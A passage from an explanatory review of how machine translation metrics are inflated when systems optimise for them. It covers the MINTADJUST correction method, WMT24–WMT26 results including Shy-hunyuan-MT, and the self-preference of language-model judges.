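MINTADJUST's five wins are for translation from English into German, Spanish, Czech, Russian and Hindi. The Czech win is a tie, since every method except chrF scores 0.9983, and the Russian win is by 0.0002. MINTADJUST is third for Ukrainian and Chinese if tied methods share one place, but every other method except chrF scored higher.

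MINTADJUST fails most clearly on English-Ukrainian, where SPA drops from 0.8138 to 0.7154. The score against strong rivals doesn't change, so the drop comes from comparisons with weaker systems. With about ten rivals, one comparison that flips from clearly right to clearly wrong lowers SPA by 0.1, so a single weaker system may account for the whole drop. AUTORANK-Ins averages the same four metrics and falls to almost the same value, 0.7156, which suggests the drop comes more from the input metrics than from the regression. Without English-Ukrainian, MINTADJUST would lead COMET by 0.8390 to 0.8291, and more than half of that lead would come from English-Japanese.

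(In the paper's breakdown by language pair, the rows for AUTORANK and AUTORANK-Ins appear to be swapped. The row labelled AUTORANK averages 0.8190, which is the overall result for AUTORANK-Ins, and the other row averages 0.8199. The figure of 0.7156 assumes the swap.)

Against strong rivals, correction does not change the score for six of the 11 language pairs. Japanese-Chinese accounts for about 60% of the total gain over COMET, but even there the corrected score is only 0.2660, well below the 0.5 that a metric would get for calling every comparison a tie. English-Chinese, where the raters had preferred GPT-4, is one of the six unchanged pairs. xCOMET and COMETKIWI get the same score for it, 0.7903, so the corrected scores probably still put TOWER-V2 clearly ahead of GPT-4.

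TOWER-V2 has only two strong rivals in Icelandic, because Gemini 1.5 Pro did not take part, so the results closely resemble the two-rival example above. Every neural metric and every combination scores 0.5015, while chrF scores 0.9985. These scores are consistent with the raters putting TOWER-V2 clearly ahead of one rival and clearly behind the other. chrF got both comparisons right, but MINTADJUST got one wrong, even though chrF was one of its four inputs.

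chrF also beats MINTADJUST against strong rivals in English-Japanese, Czech-Ukrainian and Japanese-Chinese. This doesn't make it a better judge, since it scores 0.0193 in English-Czech. In English-Spanish and Japanese-Chinese, the scores of chrF and xCOMET add up to exactly 1, as they would if xCOMET put TOWER-V2 clearly ahead of every strong rival and chrF put it clearly behind every one. In such a pair, whichever metric's blanket verdict is closer to the human ratings gets the higher score.

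The breakdown also shows that METAMETRICS-MT's overall SPA is low mainly because of English-German, where it scores 0.7514 against 0.8912 for most other methods, even though it had human ratings to learn from for that pair. Pombal and colleagues attribute part of the metric's weakness to missing training data, since the WMT23 ratings include no Icelandic or Hindi. This is plausible at the instance level. In Icelandic, for example, its accuracy is 0.5908 against 0.6565 for MINTADJUST. But its system-level scores in those two languages are almost the same as xCOMET's.

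### Changing the inputs and the training systems

Pombal and colleagues then varied each method's input metrics and the systems that supply the training translations. They report SPA over all rivals.

| Input metrics | AUTORANK-Ins | MINTADJUST, trained on TOWER-V2 greedy | MINTADJUST, trained on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MINTADJUST, trained on all other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 0.8190 | 0.8278 | 0.8263 | 0.8347 |
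| All eight except COMET | 0.8334 | 0.8356 | 0.8338 | 0.8356 |
| QE metrics only | 0.8199 | 0.8199 | 0.8199 | 0.8199 |
| Reference-based only | 0.8457 | 0.8512 | 0.8615 | 0.8656 |
| Neural only | 0.8199 | 0.8225 | 0.8205 | 0.8236 |
| Lexical only | 0.5605 | 0.6074 | 0.6014 | 0.6505 |

Training on another system's translations works about as well as training on TOWER-V2's greedy output. This is useful because outside evaluators rarely have a clean version of the system they are judging. The WMT24 organisers, for example, had no greedy output from TOWER-V2. Training on translations from all the other systems gave the best or joint-best results with every set of inputs, although the paper does not mention excluding entries that had themselves used COMET.

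The choice of input metrics matters more than the training system. With reference-based metrics alone (chrF, BLEU, BLEURT, and the versions of xCOMET and MetricX that use references), SPA rises to between 0.8512 and 0.8656, a much larger gain over uncorrected COMET than in the main results. With QE metrics alone, it stays at 0.8199, the score for declaring TOWER-V2 the winner everywhere. One likely reason is that COMET-based MBR raises the QE metrics along with COMET, as it did in the experiments on WMT23 data, so predictions based on them keep much of the inflation. Removing the three QE metrics from the set of eight raised SPA by 0.0156 when the forest was trained on greedy output.

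Much of this gain does not depend on MINTADJUST. AUTORANK-Ins averages the same reference-based metrics and reaches 0.8457 without training or information about which metric interfered. MINTADJUST's forest adds between 0.0055 and 0.0199 to that figure.

The reference-based result also needs a test on new data. Pombal and colleagues compared six sets of inputs on the same 11 language pairs, and the best of several results on one test set tends to look better than it is. They present the reference-based result as evidence of room for improvement and keep the original four metrics for their main results. Evaluators using MINTADJUST now have some reason to prefer reference-based inputs, but the gain will probably be smaller than 0.8656 suggests.

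### Statistical tests, code and reuse

The paper reports no significance test between methods, though such tests are usual in this field. Thompson and colleagues describe one that repeatedly shuffles scores between two metrics to see how often chance would produce a difference as large as the real one, and WMT uses tests of this kind to group metrics that it cannot reliably tell apart. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the lead of 0.0071 against strong rivals is more than noise. There are only 32 such comparisons, three in each language pair except Icelandic, which has two.

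The experiment also covers only one interfering metric and one affected system. The 11 language pairs add some variety, but all involve the same model and decoding method. Pombal and colleagues did not apply MINTADJUST to their models trained on filtered data, for which no human ratings exist, or to a system that had used BLEURT or MetricX.

Guerreiro and colleagues promised to release their code on publication. The paper's record in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, still includes that promise, but neither the record nor the journal's own page links to a repository. The method should still be fairly easy to rebuild, because the paper lists the exact version of every metric and the settings of the forest, and Kocmi and colleagues released the WMT24 data. TOWER-V2's greedy translations were not part of its submission, so an outsider would have to train on the other systems, but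 doing so worked slightly better anyway.

No one outside the team appears to have tested or reused MINTADJUST so far. Later work has taken up the warning about interference more than the correction. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) cites *Adding Chocolate to Mint* as its reason for evaluating translations with different metrics from the one used to select them. It also adds human ratings for English-Japanese, but does not list MINTADJUST among its safeguards. *Remedy-R* (2025), which presents a new translation metric, also cites the paper.

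## Setting up an evaluation when systems have been optimised for metrics

MINTADJUST corrects one metric's scores after interference has distorted them. An evaluator who can plan ahead may prefer measures that are harder to inflate. The simplest is a single metric that the developers did not use.

### A different single metric

Switching to a different metric for evaluation takes almost no effort, but Pombal and colleagues consider it a poor solution because the new metric may share the old one's errors. A 2024 study by Kovacs and colleagues illustrates the problem. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, produce 128 candidate translations of each source text and used various metrics to choose among them. In six language pairs, raters then marked errors in translations of 400 passages per pair. The errors add up to a penalty between 0 and 25, where lower is better. Greedy translations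 averaged 1.52, and those chosen with the reference-free version of MetricX averaged 1.77. But across all 14 language pairs in the study, choosing with that metric raised scores on the largest xCOMET model from 82.3 to 84.4 and on the largest COMETKIWI model from 76.8 to 78.3. An evaluator who had switched to either metric would have reported an improvement.

COMET-22, BLEURT and chrF all fell, so some replacements would have exposed the problem. The difficulty is knowing which ones beforehand.

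### A mixed set of metrics

Using several metrics makes an evaluation less dependent on happening to pick the right one. In a passage that Kovacs and colleagues examined, a seller says that an item has not shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. The translation that ranked first under both MetricX and xCOMET said the item was not in stock. Its xCOMET score was a perfect 1.000, slightly higher than that of the accurate greedy translation. But the COMETKIWI score fell from 0.83 to 0.70, and the COMET-22 score from 0.74 to 0.68, so an evaluator who checked all four metrics would have seen that they disagreed.

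Developers can mix metrics too. Kovacs and colleagues ranked 128 candidate translations under each metric and kept the one with the best average rank. Their best combination used every metric whose licence allowed commercial use, including lexical ones. Its average penalty was 1.27, compared with 1.59 for MetricX alone, and it was significantly better than greedy decoding. The experiment used only one translation model and one rater per translation, but it is good evidence that choosing with many metrics produces better translations than choosing with one.

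Evaluation is harder when a system has used a dozen metrics to choose its output, because few other metrics are left to grade it with. Kovacs and colleagues needed human raters to show that their combination of metrics worked.

Pombal and colleagues favour using many metrics, and MINTADJUST does so itself, but they call it a partial solution. The WMT organisers gave it a large-scale test in 2025. According to the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, AUTORANK now combined five scores for most language pairs:

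- GPT-4.1 and Command A, two language models acting as judges without a reference, through a prompt called GEMBA-ESA
- MetricX-24 and xCOMET-XL, two trained metrics that use references
- COMETKIWI-XL, a trained QE metric

The organisers also changed how they put the metrics on a common scale. For each metric, a system's score x became

z = (x − median score) / (best score − 25th-percentile score)

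The organisers averaged the five z values with equal weights and rescaled the result so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems. Measuring from the 25th percentile prevents one very bad system from shrinking the differences between the good ones. It does not correct inflated scores at the top. The organisers also warned that the trained metrics were highly correlated and that some participants had used GEMBA-ESA as a training signal.

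### Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25

The results of the WMT25 shared task justified this warning. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking in every language pair that human raters later judged, except English-Bhojpuri. The raters placed it considerably lower, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished in the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs.

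The individual scores show where the metrics disagreed:

| | Egyptian Arabic, Shy | Egyptian Arabic, Gemini | Czech, Shy | Czech, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKIWI-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.639 | 0.574 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to 0 is better) | −5.7 | −7.6 | −5.5 | −6.2 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
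| Human raters (0–100) | 3.2 | 60.6 | 87.1 | 88.7 |

In both languages, Shy-hunyuan-MT scored higher than Gemini on the three trained metrics, while the two judges and the human raters preferred Gemini. AUTORANK weights all five automatic scores equally, so the three trained metrics outweighed the two judges. If most of the metrics in a mixed set are related, the set offers less protection than its size suggests.

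The Egyptian Arabic gap is very large, but interference may explain little of it. Kocmi and colleagues note that many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. QE metrics typically don't take the target language as an input, so they would miss this, whereas the GEMBA-ESA prompt specifies the target language. Several other entries also had good metric scores but human scores below 5. Czech is a cleaner comparison, and human raters scored the two systems only 1.6 points apart there.

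"Considerably lower" also fits some language pairs much better than others. The organisers give each system a range of ranks, because the ratings aren't always precise enough to fix a single place, and they count the human translation as an entry. Shy-hunyuan-MT's range began at first or second place in seven of the 16 pairs, including Italian, Korean and Russian. It began at third to fifth in five more, at sixth in Maasai and at eighth in Japanese. The raters put it far down only in Egyptian Arabic (11th to 16th) and Bhojpuri (19th and last). In 10 pairs it was the best open model with at most 20 billion parameters. Like TOWER-V2 the year before, it was a good system whose metric scores were too high.

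Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's training may be the reason. The developers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same input and reinforces the higher-scoring ones. The scores came from xCOMET-XXL and GEMBA, with DeepSeek V3 as the judge for GEMBA. Confirming this explanation would require a version trained without these metrics.

For Bhojpuri and Maasai, AUTORANK consisted only of chrF++, a variant of chrF, because nobody had established that the other metrics work for these languages. For Bhojpuri, chrF++ correctly ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT low. For Maasai, it ranked the system first, although the raters gave it 4.8 points out of 100, compared with 9.8 for Gemini.

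### Metrics held back from developers

Pombal and colleagues propose that organisers of shared tasks go further and split metrics into two groups, ideally unrelated, with one for development and the other reserved for evaluation. They argue that banning the evaluation metrics from training is not enough, because optimising for one metric can raise the scores of others without helping human readers. Organisers would also need to know how the metrics are related and allow for it.

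A rule against training on AUTORANK's metrics would not have excluded Shy-hunyuan-MT, because its known training signals were a larger xCOMET model and a different GEMBA judge. A broader rule against training on any metric from the same families would have covered both. But MetricX, which was not among the reported training signals, also scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini in Czech and Egyptian Arabic, so removing the metrics related to its known training signals would not necessarily have corrected the ranking.

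A ban would also be hard to enforce, because developers of closed systems don't have to disclose which metrics they used. Filtering with metrics is so common that the WMT25 organisers themselves supplied COMETKIWI scores with most of the training data they recommended, then used a larger COMETKIWI model in AUTORANK. Anyone can download a published metric, so organisers would need a new metric, kept secret until the evaluation, to be sure developers hadn't used it. Outsiders could not check such a metric beforehand.

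Even so, holding back some metrics seems worthwhile when organisers have the resources. It prevents developers from optimising directly for the final score, and disagreement between the held-back metrics and the others would show which systems to examine first.

### Metrics that report uncertainty

A metric can also include an estimate of uncertainty with each score, for example by running several slightly different copies of its model and measuring how much their scores vary. Pombal and colleagues suggest studying how such metrics behave under interference, as a first step towards metrics that can detect gaming. If optimisation pushes a system towards unusual translations, the copies' scores for those translations might vary more, and the evaluator could send them to human raters.

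Measuring a metric's uncertainty by how much several copies of it disagree would take few resources, but "Adding Chocolate to Mint" doesn't test the idea. It could fail because copies trained on the same human ratings may learn the same mistake and agree on it. Low uncertainty would then make an inflated score look more trustworthy.

Pombal and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kamigaito and colleagues that used several copies of one metric to choose a system's translations. The copies were trained from different starting points, and averaging their scores made MBR decoding more reliable. Averaging can reduce random errors in a metric, but not errors that come from the shared training data.

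### Human raters

Pombal and colleagues use human judgement as their standard and mainly ask for more human ratings of metric-optimised systems. Kovacs and colleagues also advise human evaluation, where feasible, for any system that uses a metric to choose its output.

Human evaluation takes considerable time. At WMT25, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100, a method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). For English-Japanese, they made 7,182 annotations at an average of 89 seconds each, which is about 178 hours of work, or a little over nine hours per system.

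Annotators also disagree with each other. On passages that all of them scored, the correlation between their scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. A researcher who re-examined the Serbian results found that annotators had left some invented words unmarked and had penalised text in the Latin alphabet inconsistently. One advantage of human ratings is that developers are unlikely to have optimised for these particular annotators' mistakes, but detecting a small difference between two systems still takes many ratings.

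Even a small human evaluation can settle a conflict between metrics. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* used one COMETKIWI model to choose among up to 1,024 candidates and kept it out of the evaluation. As the number of candidates grew, neural metric scores kept rising in the six high-resource language pairs, while the lexical metrics BLEU and chrF++ peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. Four annotators rated 50 English-Japanese passages for each model size. Going from one candidate to 1,024 raised the average rating from 44.66 to 67.42 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 69.42 to 74.58 for the 72-billion-parameter model. These ratings confirmed that the translations had improved and that the lexical metrics had understated the gain.

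In English-Icelandic the same study suggests the opposite. Neural scores again rose with more candidates, but BLEU and chrF++ dropped sharply for all except the largest model, whose rivals often mixed in text from unrelated languages such as Chinese. Nobody rated the Icelandic output, but the lexical metrics were probably right. An evaluator who had learned from Japanese to trust the neural metrics would have drawn the wrong conclusion. (The separation of metrics was also incomplete, since two of the evaluation metrics, COMET-22 and xCOMET, are relatives of COMETKIWI.)

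### What changed at WMT26

Up to and including 2025, AUTORANK also helped to decide which systems human raters saw. The WMT25 organisers could rate only about 18 systems per language pair. They used the automatic ranking to select the eight best open systems of limited size, and then to fill the remaining places. Systems that were not selected kept their automatic rank as the official result. A system with inflated metric scores could therefore take a place from a better one, and the human evaluation would never show that the excluded system was better.

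WMT (2026) announced that human raters would judge all submitted systems except obviously broken ones and, if there were very many entries, perhaps the weakest closed ones. It also said it would not release preliminary results from automatic metrics. Without a preliminary ranking, 2026 has no direct equivalent of the comparisons that exposed TOWER-V2 and Shy-hunyuan-MT. But the partial human results published so far suggest that choosing by metric still goes wrong.

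For *In the Blind* (2026), Kanojia, Lo and colleagues built machine-made references for 16 language pairs, 10 of which had no human references. Seven models produced 80,063 candidate translations of 3,277 documents, and quality estimation (QE) metrics helped to choose one translation for each document. In the first version, which combined MetricX and COMETKIWI, a language-identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language, though nine of these were false alarms in Indonesian. Of the 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian.

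MBR, which chooses by agreement between candidates, still left 87 flagged documents, because several candidates in the same wrong language raise each other's scores. Kanojia and colleagues subtracted a penalty whenever the language identification program detected the wrong language in a candidate. This removed all 154 flagged cases and slightly improved the average MetricX score.

The remaining selection errors were harder to see. WMT's raters scored the final references as if they were another system's translations. The references were within two ESA points of the strongest systems where the selector had kept a translation by a leading general-purpose model, but 14 to 17 points behind where it had kept one by an open model specialised in translation. Kanojia and colleagues had warned that developers may have tuned the candidate systems on the same families of metrics, which would make this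 another case of interference. But the metrics may instead be too weak for the task. On WMT25 data, MetricX picked the translation that people preferred only 58.3% of the time.

The machine-made references were still useful for ranking systems. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation, the researchers ranked 30 systems by chrF and compared that ranking with the raters'. The rank correlation was 0.83 with the machine-made references and 0.82 with the human ones. But GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the machine-made references, ranked first by chrF across the full set and eighth according to the raters. A lexical metric is a useful check on neural metrics largely because its reference comes from outside the systems under test. When one of those systems writes the reference, chrF can be biased too.

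### Reward models and language models as judges

The problem extends beyond translation because a reward model, which scores a language model's outputs during training, does the same job as a metric. In the reranking study, researchers reproduced a method that trains Qwen2.5, an open language model, with a COMETKIWI model as the reward. On English-Chinese, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.01 on xCOMET, against 73.62 for the ordinary version, and also did better on MetricX, but its BLEU score was lower, at 27.8 against 35.2. This resembles the pattern Pombal and colleagues found with MBR decoding, but without human ratings we can't tell how much of the gain on the neural metrics reflected better translation.

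Using language models as judges adds the risk of self-preference. Pombal and colleagues cite several 2024 studies, including one on translation, in which judges favoured outputs from their own model family. In one of these studies, Verga and colleagues propose a panel of different judges as a remedy. In an April 2026 paper on judges that grade answers against a list of criteria, Pombal, Rei and Martins found that using several judges together reduces the bias but does not remove it.

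The WMT25 scores for English-Czech suggest another limit of such panels. As a judge, GPT-4.1 gave its own translations 89.7 points, second only to Gemini's, while human raters placed them seventh to ninth. Self-preference alone may not explain this, because Command A, a judge from a different company, also gave GPT-4.1's translations its highest score, 84.2, and ranked its own tenth. GPT-4.1's translations may have had qualities that both judges rewarded and the human raters did not. Adding a second judge can dilute a model's preference for its own writing, but it doesn't help when the judges share a preference.
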